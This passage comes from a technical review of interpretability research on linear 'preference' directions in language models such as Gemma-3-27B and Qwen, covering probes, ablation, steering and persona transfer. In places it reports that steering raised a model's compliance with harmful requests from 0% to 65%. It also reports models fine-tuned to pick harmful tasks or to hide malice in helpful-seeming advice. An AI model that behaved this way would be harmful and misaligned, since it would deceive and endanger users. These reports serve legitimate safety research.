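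Gemma has other directions that could play this role, since probes retrained without the preference vector still predicted utilities well on familiar topics. This doesn't prove that Gemma uses them.

Ablation could also fail because the probe's weights differ from the direction the model reads. Take the earlier example of a layer with activations (v + 3n, n), where v is the task's value and the probe's weights are (1, −3). Removing the probe's direction, after scaling it to length one, leaves

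(0.9v + 3n, n + 0.3v)

If the next layer reads only the first entry, the ablation removes just a tenth of the value signal. The model's choices therefore hardly change, even though the model has no other value signal and depends completely on this one. Adding a large enough multiple of the probe's vector would still raise the first entry and steer the choice.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a mismatch of this kind in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations at layer 20 into features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with a truth probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 11% to 14% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

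Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, although this changed the probe's output more. The truth probe's direction as a whole could affect behaviour, but many of the features most closely aligned with it contributed little to that effect. The same may be true of Gemma-3-27B's preference vector.

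Successful steering doesn't show which direction a model normally uses. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the autoencoder features for the same concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The matching features appeared among a vector's top 20 features no more than 0.4% of the time. This may partly be a failure of the autoencoder, since its features are an imperfect guide to what a model represents. Still, a vector can apparently push a model towards a behaviour without matching the features that researchers associate with that behaviour.

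### Why might random directions do more damage?

The damage from ablating random directions is puzzling, because each ablation should remove only about 1.4% of a typical activation vector's length, and adding a random direction at up to 6% of that length had no effect in the steering experiment. The steering measure averages over all choices, so switches towards and away from the steered task would cancel out, while the ablation measure counts every switch. But ablating the preference vector changed only 1% to 2% of choices on the ablation measure, so ablating random directions must have disturbed something that ablating the preference vector did not.

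They may have disturbed a few unusually large entries in the activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are individual numbers that are extremely large at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are entries that are large at most tokens. Massive activations seem hard for a model to do without. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models recreated them at the first token even when the models had a separate, protected channel for their answers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that ablating outlier entries significantly reduces performance.

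A random direction has some weight on every entry, including the largest ones. Suppose one entry of the first token's vector is 10,000 and the other entries have a combined length of 100. A random direction typically has a weight of about 0.014 on the large entry, so its reading is about 136. Removing the direction subtracts a vector of that length, spread over all the entries, and this is longer than the other entries combined. A direction with no weight on the large entry would typically remove a vector of length 1.4.

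The preference vector could be close to that second case. A large entry that varies for reasons unrelated to utility would add noise to the probe's predictions, so the regression would tend to give it little weight. Ablating the preference vector would then barely change the outliers. The two interventions would also differ because steering changes only the tasks' tokens, while ablation changes every token, including the first.

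This remains a hypothesis for Gemma-3-27B. Outlier sizes vary greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. But Gahtan and colleagues found very large activations at the first token of the closely related Gemma-3-12B. The random directions that Gilg and colleagues used had the same length as the preference vector, but removing them doesn't necessarily take away the same amount of the activation. If the hypothesis is right, the results of the random controls reflect outliers, not how Gemma computes preferences. The finding that Gemma makes nearly all the same choices without the preference vector would still stand.

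### The result on Qwen

Steering has worked only on Gemma. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicts utilities with a correlation of 0.946, but steering along its direction moved the choice by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Gemma, steering moved the choice across almost the whole scale. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, which is too few to distinguish a shift of 0.06 from no effect, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been hard to miss.

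Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may respond differently to this kind of steering because of its architecture. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large set of feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A smaller relative, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time, according to *Routes of Reasoning* (2026). Adding a vector to the stream changes the input to both the router and the experts, so it could send a token to different experts, with unpredictable results. *Routes of Reasoning* steers such models by changing the router's scores, which switches particular experts on or off.

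The failure could also come from steering at just one layer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's weights at a single layer did not change a model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the intervention worked at first but disappeared within a few layers, which the paper attributes to the model repairing itself. Steering a range of layers together made the effect last until the output. If Qwen also cancels the added vector, the pilot's intervention was too brief to test whether Qwen uses the direction when choosing. Such repair would also be evidence against passive persistence in Qwen, because later layers would be removing a signal that should have stayed in the residual stream.

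## Is there one preference direction or several, and does it survive a change of persona?

Gemma makes almost the same choices after researchers remove its preference vector, so other directions probably carry information about preference too. Gilg and colleagues looked for them at layer 32 with a technique called repeated projection.

### Removing one direction after another

The technique comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to strip a protected attribute, such as gender, from a model's representations. Applied to preferences, it works as follows:

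1. Train a probe on the activations x to predict utility, and call its weights w₀.
2. Remove each activation vector's component along w₀, with the same formula as in ablation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains. Nothing is left along w₀, so its weights, w₁, must use other directions.
4. Remove w₁ as well, and continue until no probe can predict utility.

After each removal, Gilg and colleagues tested the new probe on held-out tasks from topics in its training data, and its correlation with utility barely fell. They also tested it on topics absent from that data, leaving out each of 13 topics in turn. On these, the correlation collapsed after the first removal.

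Many directions in the activations can identify a favoured topic such as mathematics, so a probe can still use others on familiar topics after one is removed. Predicting preferences well on a new topic requires a signal that relates to preference in the same way across topics, and most of that signal lies along w₀. Gilg and colleagues conclude that w₀ is the dominant direction for generalising to new topics, and that the later directions encode features of particular topics. They claim that at least one direction predicts and steers preferences, but not that it is the only one.

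A single dominant direction can combine several features. Suppose that a task's difficulty, length and tone are independent, vary equally and contribute equally to its utility. The best probe then adds them up. Removing that sum leaves combinations such as difficulty minus length, which don't correlate with utility. Accuracy would therefore collapse after one removal even though utility depended on three descriptive features. So the collapse on unseen topics doesn't show that w₀ represents value.

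Repeated projection can also find too many directions. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) shows with a counterexample that this technique is not always the best way to remove information that a linear regression could use. In the earlier example of a layer with activations (v + 3n, n), where v is value and n is unrelated, removing the probe's direction leaves (0.9v + 3n, 0.3v + n). A second probe can still find value there, with a correlation of 0.29, although the layer had only one value signal. Removing (1, 0), the direction in which the activations move when value changes, would have left only n.

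In general, removing a single direction is enough to stop every linear probe from predicting utility. That direction consists of the covariance of each activation entry with utility, and removing it leaves no entry, or weighted sum of entries, that covaries with utility. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) similarly reports that, for concepts with two classes, removing the difference between the class averages is more effective and less intrusive than repeated projection. So the number of probes that researchers can train in succession doesn't measure how many dimensions a representation has.

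### Is there a second preference direction?

Gilg and colleagues also have more direct evidence for a second dimension. They applied the first three directions to activations recorded under 20 persona prompts and compared the scores with each persona's own utilities. The median correlation was 0.58 for w₀ and 0.55 for w₁. For w₂, the mean correlation was about 0.50 for personas with positive or intrinsic values, but only about 0.16 for prompts that explicitly inverted the model's usual preferences. They infer that personas change preferences along at least two dimensions, with a third that is sensitive to whether the persona's preferences are reversed.

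w₁'s strong performance here is odd, because probes fail on unseen topics once w₀ is removed. Perhaps the persona tests used topics that were in the training data. If so, w₁ could score well for any persona whose preferences overlap with the model's usual ones, just by tracking the topics that both prefer. A median over 20 personas would hide failures on the few with reversed preferences, which are the failures seen with w₂. The results for w₁ on the reversed personas alone would be much more informative.

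Two perpendicular directions can also detect the same thing, as the first and second probes do in the example with activations (v + 3n, n). The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that several directions can predict preferences than for the claim that Gemma represents two kinds of value.

### Predicting another persona's preferences

If the preference vector represents value for whichever character the model is playing, a probe trained on one character should work on others. Gilg and colleagues tested this with the Assistant, the character Gemma plays without a persona prompt, and six prompted personas: Aura, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and an evil character. To avoid testing personas that were nearly the same, they first measured the preferences of 15 candidates on 500 tasks, grouped those with similar preferences and sampled from different groups. They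 added Aura later to represent one of these groups.

The baseline for each result is how well the Assistant's own utilities predict the other persona's. If the Assistant's probe only predicted what the Assistant would like, it should not beat this baseline, but it did so for all six personas. The most striking case is the evil persona, whose utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. The Assistant's probe, applied to activations recorded under the evil prompt, predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243.

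This is a clear improvement on the baseline but a weak prediction, because a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variation. A positive correlation also doesn't mean that the probe's scores reflect the evil persona's preference for harmful tasks. Suppose a task's interest, i, and harmfulness, h, are independent and have equal variance. The Assistant's utility is i − 1.2h and the evil persona's is i + 1.2h, so their correlation is −0.18. Now suppose the evil prompt only weakens the effect of harm on the probe's score, which becomes i − 0.5h. The score's correlation with the evil persona's utilities is then +0.23, although harmful tasks still receive lower scores.

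That example resembles the earlier result at the end of the user's message, where the evil prompt narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless requests without reversing it. The transfer result therefore shows that the persona affects the probe's score, but not whether the score reflects what the evil persona likes or just a weakening of the Assistant's aversion to harm.

The result also differs from an earlier one. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.16 with the utilities of a sadist who has the same name, Damien Kross, as the later evil persona. The correlation was 0.73 for an aesthete, 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner, and 0.38 for a villain who is less consistently evil. The earlier probe used a different layer, token and set of tasks, which may explain the change, but the sign of the correlation is evidently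 not robust.

A probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist's preferences with a correlation of 0.68. Gilg takes this as a sign that the personas share evaluative structure. The correlation may also reflect similar tastes, since a probe that only detected the manipulation and chaos the villain likes would still predict many of the sadist's preferences.

### What the probes keep from their training persona

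Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six, which gives 42 ordered pairs. The correlation was positive in every pair and exceeded the correlation between the two personas' utilities. The mean correlation across pairs stayed near 0.44 from layer 25 to layer 53, so the result doesn't depend on their choice of layer 32.

Transfer varies widely between personas. The contrarian's probe transferred best at every layer tested, even though it was the least accurate at predicting its own persona's preferences. The slacker's probe transferred worst, despite being the most accurate on its own persona. This may be because a slacker's choices depend on how much effort a task takes, which would be easy to detect but of little use for predicting what a mathematician wants. Transfer can also be much better in one direction than the other. Between the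 evil persona and the mathematician, the correlations in the two directions differ by 0.45, compared with a median difference of 0.19.

To find out where the errors come from, Gilg and colleagues compared each probe's predictions with three sets of utilities, using the 30 pairs that don't involve the Assistant. The predictions had a mean correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona the model was playing, 0.67 with those of the persona the probe had been trained on, and 0.38 with the Assistant's. When they controlled for the current persona's utilities, the correlation with the training persona's utilities was still 0.67.

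When the model changes persona, the probes' predictions look more like the preferences of the persona they were trained on than those of the new one. A probe that measured only how favourable a task is to the current persona would not have this bias. One that detected only fixed descriptive features of the task would keep predicting what its training persona liked, whichever persona the model was playing. The probes fall between these extremes, which is some of the best evidence that they combine an evaluative signal with descriptive features.

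The same comparison is relevant to the Shoggoth picture, the view that all of a model's characters are masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent had stable preferences resembling the Assistant's, the predictions of probes trained on any persona might resemble those preferences. After controlling for both the training persona and the current one, Gilg and colleagues found that the predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the Assistant's. They found no clear sign of preferences common to all the characters.

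Training on several personas at once improves transfer to a new one. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the mean correlation on a new persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. We would expect this if the personas share a signal, because features that predict one persona's preferences but not another's would be less useful in training. But a larger set of personas is also more likely to include one whose tastes resemble the new persona's, which would improve predictions without any shared representation of value.

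### Steering other personas

Steering transfers across personas much better than prediction does. Gilg and colleagues added the Assistant's preference vector at layer 23 while Gemma played each of the six prompted personas, steering one task up and the other down. Averaged over the personas, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 at a strength of −0.06 to about 0.95 at +0.06. For individual personas, the increase ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect.

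The evil persona chose the harmless task when the vector was added to that task's tokens. This suggests that the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If it did, it would push the evil persona towards the harmful task regardless of which task's tokens received it. The effect also survived when the researchers put the persona prompt in an earlier message than the choice between tasks. The choice probability then ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when both were in the same message.

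In open-ended conversation, adding the vector seemed to make the evil persona more evil and the contrarian more contrarian. It did not measurably change how evil the Assistant was, although at a strength of 0.05 it raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. These results are consistent with the direction representing something like "favourable to the current character", but the evidence that it amplifies personas comes from a small set of contexts.

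The steering and prediction results may differ because steering tests how the model uses the direction, while the prediction tests examine how the model writes to it. In steering, the researchers add the vector themselves, and the layers after layer 23 respond to it in much the same way under every persona. This doesn't show that each persona's valuations lie along that vector without intervention. The prediction tests examine the signal the model produces on its own, which overlaps only partly between personas.

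### Personas in the weights

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can give a model a character by changing its weights, whereas a prompt changes only the text the model reads. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples, half written in the voice of a sadist and half containing bad medical or financial advice. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs, while its scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed within about a point of the original's.

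The probes barely transferred between the Assistant and the sadist. At layer 38, the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the Assistant's. On their own personas, the probes had correlations of 0.94 and 0.71, respectively. Gilg and colleagues describe this as a clear negative result, well below the 0.4 to 0.7 typical of prompted personas.

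That comparison may be too harsh. The typical range comes from Gemma, where the Assistant's probe reached only 0.243 on the prompted evil persona. A fairer baseline would be the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the sadist's, which Gilg and colleagues use everywhere else. The sadist's preferences across topics are roughly the reverse of the Assistant's, so that correlation could be strongly negative, and −0.10 might then be an improvement. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the researchers used a sadist prompt when they recorded the sadist's activations.

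Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and applied it to eleven versions fine-tuned to have personalities such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. It beat the baseline on all eleven. One version was trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's, but the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with them. These figures are almost the same as those for the evil persona on Gemma, although the Llama version was given no persona prompt.

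The results for all eleven characters use whichever of five layers worked best for each, an advantage the baseline doesn't have. Gilg, posting as gilg_oscar, wrote in an online comment that appears to concern these characters that transfer was worse for those less like the Assistant. The sadist may therefore have been a hard case rather than evidence that fine-tuned characters in general use separate representations. Model size is another possible explanation. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a small model might have to fit all its characters' preferences into a common subspace, while a larger one could have room to keep them apart.

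Gilg and colleagues have become more cautious about what these results mean. In the May 2026 abstract, they described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the October abstract, they wrote that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". An earlier version already contained the same figures for mean transfer, training bias and the fine-tuned sadist, so they seem to have changed mainly their interpretation. The newer wording fits the evidence better, particularly the finding that a probe's predictions resemble its training persona's tastes more than the test persona's.

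### Sharing across layers and sharing across personas

A representation can be shared across layers without being shared across personas. If the Assistant's valuations lay along one direction from layer 26 to layer 59, and the evil persona's lay along a different direction over the same layers, a probe for the Assistant would work throughout those layers but fail on the evil persona at every one. The reverse is also possible. If all the personas shared one direction at layer 30 and a different one at layer 50, probes would transfer perfectly between personas at either layer, but not from one layer to the other.

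Gilg and colleagues tested probes on other layers only for the Assistant, and they compared personas only within one layer at a time. The steady mean of 0.44 therefore shows that personas overlap to a similar degree at different depths, but the direction they share could still change completely between layers. Likewise, the failure on the fine-tuned sadist isn't evidence against a stable axis in Gemma's late block. A developer might be able to use any layer in that block for a monitor and still find that it fails when the model adopts an unfamiliar character.

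One result in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* hints that the relationship between personas changes with depth. At layer 31, the villain's probe predicted the Assistant's preferences better than the Assistant's probe predicted the villain's, but at layer 55 the reverse was true. If both personas kept the same representations throughout the late block, we might expect the same probe to transfer better at both layers. However, Gilg tested these probes on only 250 tasks, so a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, and a small difference could change sign by chance.

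## Do other value-like directions show the same pattern across layers?

Researchers have found several directions in other models that track other kinds of value, such as how well a task is going, whether the model agrees with a statement, or how much risk it will take. Gemma's late block would be less surprising if these directions also kept the same orientation from the middle layers onward.

### Whether a task is going well

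In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction that tracks whether a model's current approach will succeed. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, where a value function estimates the future reward an agent can expect from its current situation. A dull task could have a high value in this sense if the model is likely to complete it correctly.

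They built the axis from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The user answers each attempt with +1 or −1, and the player gets up to five attempts per paragraph. The player discovers the criterion at a randomly chosen paragraph and succeeds at the first attempt from then on. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from Anthropic, wrote the player's turns, so Qwen only read these games.

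The value axis is computed from the first paragraph the player writes after the discovery. Suppose the player writes "I just ate a sandwich", then a dash and a few more words. Success is assured once the dash appears. At each layer, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens after the dash and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. They then averaged these differences across all conversations to get that layer's value axis.

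They then computed the cosine between the axes of every pair of layers. The direction changes sharply after layer 13, and axes from before the change are nearly orthogonal to those from after it. Axes from the middle-to-late layers closely resemble one another. Gemma's preference vectors also form an early and a late group, but the late group begins 42% to 47% of the way through Gemma, compared with about 36% for Qwen3-8B.

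Unlike the Gemma cosines, which compare probe weights, this result compares differences between average activations. The similarity between late axes therefore seems to mean that a rise in value moves the activations in much the same way at many layers.

However, the tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph than those before it, so the axis may include a component for position in the text. This could make layers look more alike than they are. Suppose value moves the activations along (1, 0, 0) at one layer and (0, 1, 0) at another, and position adds (0, 0, 2) at both. The two axes are then (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Their cosine is 0.8, although the directions for value are at right angles.

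The axis from layers 21 and 22 also works on 25 criteria that Jiang and colleagues did not use to build it. A randomly chosen token from after the key point scores higher than one from before it more than 95% of the time. But the tokens being compared again differ in position, so the test does not rule out an effect of position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may contain components specific to their synthetic games.

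Results on other kinds of text are better evidence that the axis tracks something like confidence. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, then asked it whether its answer was correct. Readings on the axis were higher when Qwen replied "yes" than when it replied "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis does not simply detect agreement. Readings were also lower in attempts where Qwen changed course with a phrase like "Wait", and they dropped just before the change.

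Steering with the layer 21 axis had matching effects. Adding the axis made the model more likely to call a partial solution promising and less likely to backtrack, and the model wrote fewer comments in its code. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects.

Jiang and colleagues repeated these experiments at layers 20 and above, and several layers, including 23 and 24, showed the expected effects. They conclude that the effect belongs to the middle-to-late axis in general, not only to layer 21. But they steered each layer with its own axis, so the result would be the same if every layer had a separate direction for value. The evidence for a shared direction therefore comes from the cosines.

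### Confidence is not preference

The value axis might be the same as the preference vector, since a model could prefer tasks that it expects to do well. Jiang and colleagues tested a closely related idea by training 50 versions of Qwen to prefer a particular word, such as "accordion", when choosing from a list. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After training, the versions picked their preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

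The value axis reflected this change only partly. When the researchers placed each option in the assistant's reply, the preferred word had the highest reading in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, even though the models almost always chose that word. When the researchers read the axis at the same words in the user's prompt, the rate rose only from 19.3% to 20.2% across ten of the trained versions.

Steering an option in the user's prompt produced an even clearer difference from Gemma. In Qwen without the preference training, Jiang and colleagues added the value axis to the tokens of one word in the list. The model chose that word about 38% of the time without steering, and less often when they steered strongly in either direction. In Gemma, adding the preference vector to one task and subtracting it from the other almost completely controlled which task the model chose.

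The two experiments differ in that Gemma chose between two tasks and then carried one out, while Qwen picked a word from a longer list. Steering only one option also has a weaker effect in Gemma. Even so, if the value axis represented how favourable an option is, adding it to the option's tokens should make the option more attractive, and it does not. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the assistant's confidence in its own course of action, which does not yet exist while the model is reading the user's options.

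Jiang and colleagues found a better candidate for a direction that represents preference, which they call the boundary axis. It is the difference between the paragraph after the discovery and the paragraph in which the player makes the discovery, before any positive feedback. After the preference training, the preferred word scored higher on this axis in both the prompt and the reply. Adding the axis to a word in the prompt raised the selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that it represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to earn the user's approval.

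The boundary axis is therefore the closer counterpart of Gemma's preference vector, although it has only a small effect on choice. However, the researchers read it only at layer 19, and the axis they compared across layers was the value axis. The Qwen result shows that a direction for confidence becomes stable in the middle layers, which is not direct evidence about preference.

The two may still be related. Jiang and colleagues applied the value axis to more than 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. They read it at the last token before the reply, close to where Gilg and colleagues read preferences. Prompts that asked the model to extract information from a passage made up 33% of the highest-scoring quarter and none of the lowest-scoring quarter. Politically sensitive questions tended to score low. The pattern was much weaker or absent in the version of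 Qwen without post-training. A model might well prefer extraction requests, but the analysis compares the scores with the content of the prompts, not with the model's choices between them.

### Judging what is good and what is true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that one direction, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis, encodes both whether something is good and whether the model agrees that a statement is true.

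The researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B, a 48-layer model, about statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format the model answered A for support or B for opposition, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 9. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. They chose 134 statements with roughly equal numbers of supporting and opposing answers, so that the model's stance would be a major source of variation.

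Unlike a probe, this method finds the direction without using the answers. At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation in the activations and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's final choice. No other component had a correlation above 0.3 in absolute value.

Lu and colleagues found the first component separately for each of the two answer formats at every layer, and chose layer 28 because the two vectors correlated most strongly there, at 0.761. They applied the same procedure to seven other models and selected layers between 42% and 74% of the way through the network. The correlations at these layers ranged from 0.703, in Gemma-2-9B, to 0.852.

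This measures whether two formats share a direction at one layer, so, like the comparisons between Gemma's personas, it does not show whether different layers share a direction.

Comparing first components between layers might not show whether a value-like direction stays the same, because the first component follows whatever varies most. Suppose the model's stance has a variance of 4 along the same direction at layers 20 and 40, while the topic of the statement, along a perpendicular direction, has a variance of 1 at layer 20 and 9 at layer 40. The first component would follow stance at layer 20 and topic at layer 40, so it would turn by 90 degrees even though the direction for stance had not changed.

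Lu and colleagues provide strong evidence that different judgments share something within a layer. They built one axis from the model's classification of words as positive or negative, and another from its judgments of statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'". When they scored the same activations on these axes and on the original one, the scores correlated at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the alphabetical statements.

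The axes themselves agree much less, with correlations of only 0.556 and 0.640 with the original axis. Gemma's probes show a similar gap between their weights and their predictions. Here, this may be partly because the test items fall into two groups, such as right and wrong. If the activations form two tight clusters, any direction that separates them will give almost the same scores, apart from their scale, so a correlation of 0.995 is easier to reach than it sounds.

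The axis seems to track what the model accepts rather than what is true. In Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, the axis almost perfectly separated statements the model labeled right from those it labeled wrong, but was much worse at separating true statements from false ones.

Steering along the axis changed judgments in all eight models. The axis came from opinions on social questions, but adding it also made the models rate news headlines as more positive. In Qwen2.5-14B, it shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana". Steering could also distort reasoning. When it pushed the model to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model gave as its reason that "i" comes before "h".

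Unlike in the steering experiments on Gemma, Lu and colleagues added the vector to every token in the sequence, so they steered both words in a pair equally. If the axis encoded how much the model values each option, raising both equally would not change the difference between them. The shift towards "correct" looks more like a general leaning towards positive or affirmative answers. That is a kind of evaluation, but less specific than a value attached to one of two tasks.

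### Taking risks

A model's appetite for risk affects how it weighs possible gains against losses but does not assign a value to any one option. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions for this trait in nine ways and compared them in four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their results show how much a direction can depend on the method used to build it.

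They measured behaviour with two tasks from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the prompt describes 32 face-down cards and the model outputs how many it would turn over. Each safe card earns points, but a loss card brings a penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model outputs how many times it would pump a balloon. Each pump earns money, but a burst loses everything earned on that balloon. They also gave the models two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take specific risks.

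The nine constructions fall into four families:

- Task instructions contrast prompts such as "Take maximum risks" with prompts that urge caution.
- Own choices contrast card or balloon problems on which the model takes more risk with those on which it takes less. No text describes an attitude to risk.
- Risk dispositions contrast descriptions of people who seek risk with descriptions of people who avoid it.
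- Personality profiles contrast traits that go with more and less risk-taking in humans, such as being outgoing or reserved, and never mention risk.

For most of these, the direction at each layer is the difference between two average activations. Kocielnik and colleagues added the directions at every second layer in a band around the middle of the network. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions.

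Directions from dispositions and personality profiles changed what the models reported about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change their behaviour in any of 40 other tests. Directions from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on questionnaire answers. Directions from task instructions often affected both, but kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed components for surface cues, such as choosing a large number.

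The directions that changed behaviour were also nearly orthogonal to those that changed self-reports, so two directions that researchers would both label "risk-taking" can have little in common. The same could be true of two directions labelled "value", especially if one comes from what a model endorses and the other from what it chooses.

Even a direction built from choices in one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other. Gemma's preference vector generalises much better, to unseen topics and across many kinds of task. This suggests that the preference vector is more than a collection of cues from its training tasks, although transfer between card games and balloons is a harder test than transfer to a new topic in the same format.

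The study computed cosines at different depths, but only between different constructions at the same layer. The pair of families compared accounted for 60% of the variation in these cosines, and depth for 4.5%. The constructions therefore relate to each other in much the same way throughout the network, but the whole set could still rotate from layer to layer, as could Hollowell's emotion vectors.

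One of the interventions suggests that later layers do more than pass the added signal along. The researchers first removed from each steering vector any overlap with the other family of directions that affects behaviour. Vectors derived from the model's own choices kept 92% of their effect. When the researchers instead left the steering vector intact and removed the other family's directions from the activations at every layer and token, the effect fell to 40%. Much of the vector's influence therefore seems to pass through those directions, even though it hardly overlaps with them when it enters the network.

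Later layers may therefore turn the added signal into activity along other directions before it reaches the output. Or the second intervention may disrupt processes the model needs for any answer. Kocielnik and colleagues found signs of this with the questionnaires, where removing the surface-cue directions from the activations shifted the model's answers even without steering. Either way, a direction can have a strong effect without keeping the same form in all the layers after it is added.

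### Comparing the directions

The table sets these results beside those for Gemma's preference vector and for Hollowell's emotion vectors in Gemma-2-27B.

| Study | What the direction tracks | How researchers build it | Evidence about layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B | How strongly the model prefers a task | Regression on utilities, at the end of the user's message | Cosines of at least 0.5 between layers 29 and 59, and good transfer of probes between layers 26 and 59 |
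| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Whether the current approach will succeed | Difference between averages, over tokens after and before success is assured | Sharp turn after layer 13, then high similarity in middle-to-late layers |
| Lu and colleagues, eight models | Whether the model approves of or agrees with something | First principal component, at the last token before the answer | Agreement between answer formats within each layer, highest around the middle or somewhat later |
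| Kocielnik and colleagues, four models | Willingness to take or report risk | Mostly differences between averages, at tokens that vary with the construction | Relations between constructions within a layer change little with depth |
| Hollowell, Gemma-2-27B | 171 emotions | One vector per emotion at each layer | Arrangement of the vectors nearly identical from layer 27 to layer 34 |

The value axis is the best match for Gemma's late block. It comes from a different model and a different method, so the two-group pattern is probably not an artifact of ridge regression or of the tasks that Gilg and colleagues chose. But the value axis does not behave like a preference, and its direction still settles in a similar way, which weakens the case that the late block reflects something particular to preference. Both results could come from how these networks generally carry information forward once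 they have computed it.

The directions are measured at different tokens, which makes it hard to compare the depths at which they settle. At the last token before an answer, the late layers prepare the next word, so information about the answer's format may increasingly affect the largest component. The value axis uses an average over the tokens in a paragraph, where the model is predicting the rest of a sentence rather than a verdict. Even within one model, a direction could therefore settle at different depths for these two kinds of token.

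Lu and colleagues asked for opinions and ratings, while Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose a task and carry it out. This also matters, because self-reports differed greatly from behaviour in the risk-taking experiments. An axis for stated approval might therefore have little influence on which tasks a model takes on.

Differences between models add to the uncertainty. These studies cover models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and none of the other directions comes from Gemma-3-27B. The most closely related models are Gemma-2-27B, which Hollowell studied, and Gemma-2-9B, where Lu and colleagues found the weakest agreement between answer formats.

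<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: (1) Anthropic's "Emotion concepts" paper is left out. The research notes record that a copy was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and they ask you to confirm its use; no confirmation came with the brief. Hong's replication is left out with it. (2) The between-layer cosines for the risk-taking study (0.5 falling to near chance; 0.4 to 0.5 for the persona direction) are left out because the researcher could not verify them. -->

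## Which experiments would separate a shared representation from layer-specific ones?

Six experiments together could distinguish between a shared direction, layer-specific directions and descriptive features, and also show whether later layers actively maintain a shared direction or leave it unchanged. No single experiment could do both. Most of the six would reuse tasks, prompts and utilities that Gilg and colleagues already have.

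### Repeat the layer grids for other properties

The simplest experiment repeats the cosine and transfer comparisons for properties such as a task's topic, length or language.

If layers share a direction for value, value probes should transfer between layers at least as well as probes for most other properties. If each layer encodes value along its own direction, value probes should transfer worse than probes for properties that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. If the utility probes rely on descriptive features, they should transfer about as well as probes for those features.

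Suppose that, within the late block, value probes had an average correlation of 0.75 at layers other than their own, and topic probes had 0.74. A developer could use one value probe across the block, but there would be no reason to think that Gemma represents value in a special way, because topic would be similarly readable across layers. The descriptive account would also remain possible, since a probe that relied on topic would transfer just as well.

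If value stays at 0.75 and topic falls to 0.30, ordinary carry-forward would no longer be enough to explain the late block, because it should have preserved topic too. Topic features would also explain the value probes' transfer poorly. This result would justify looking for whatever keeps value's direction stable. It would not show that the direction is evaluative, because another descriptive feature, such as difficulty, might also transfer at 0.75. It also would not show that later layers actively maintain the direction, because they might just write less along it than along topic's.

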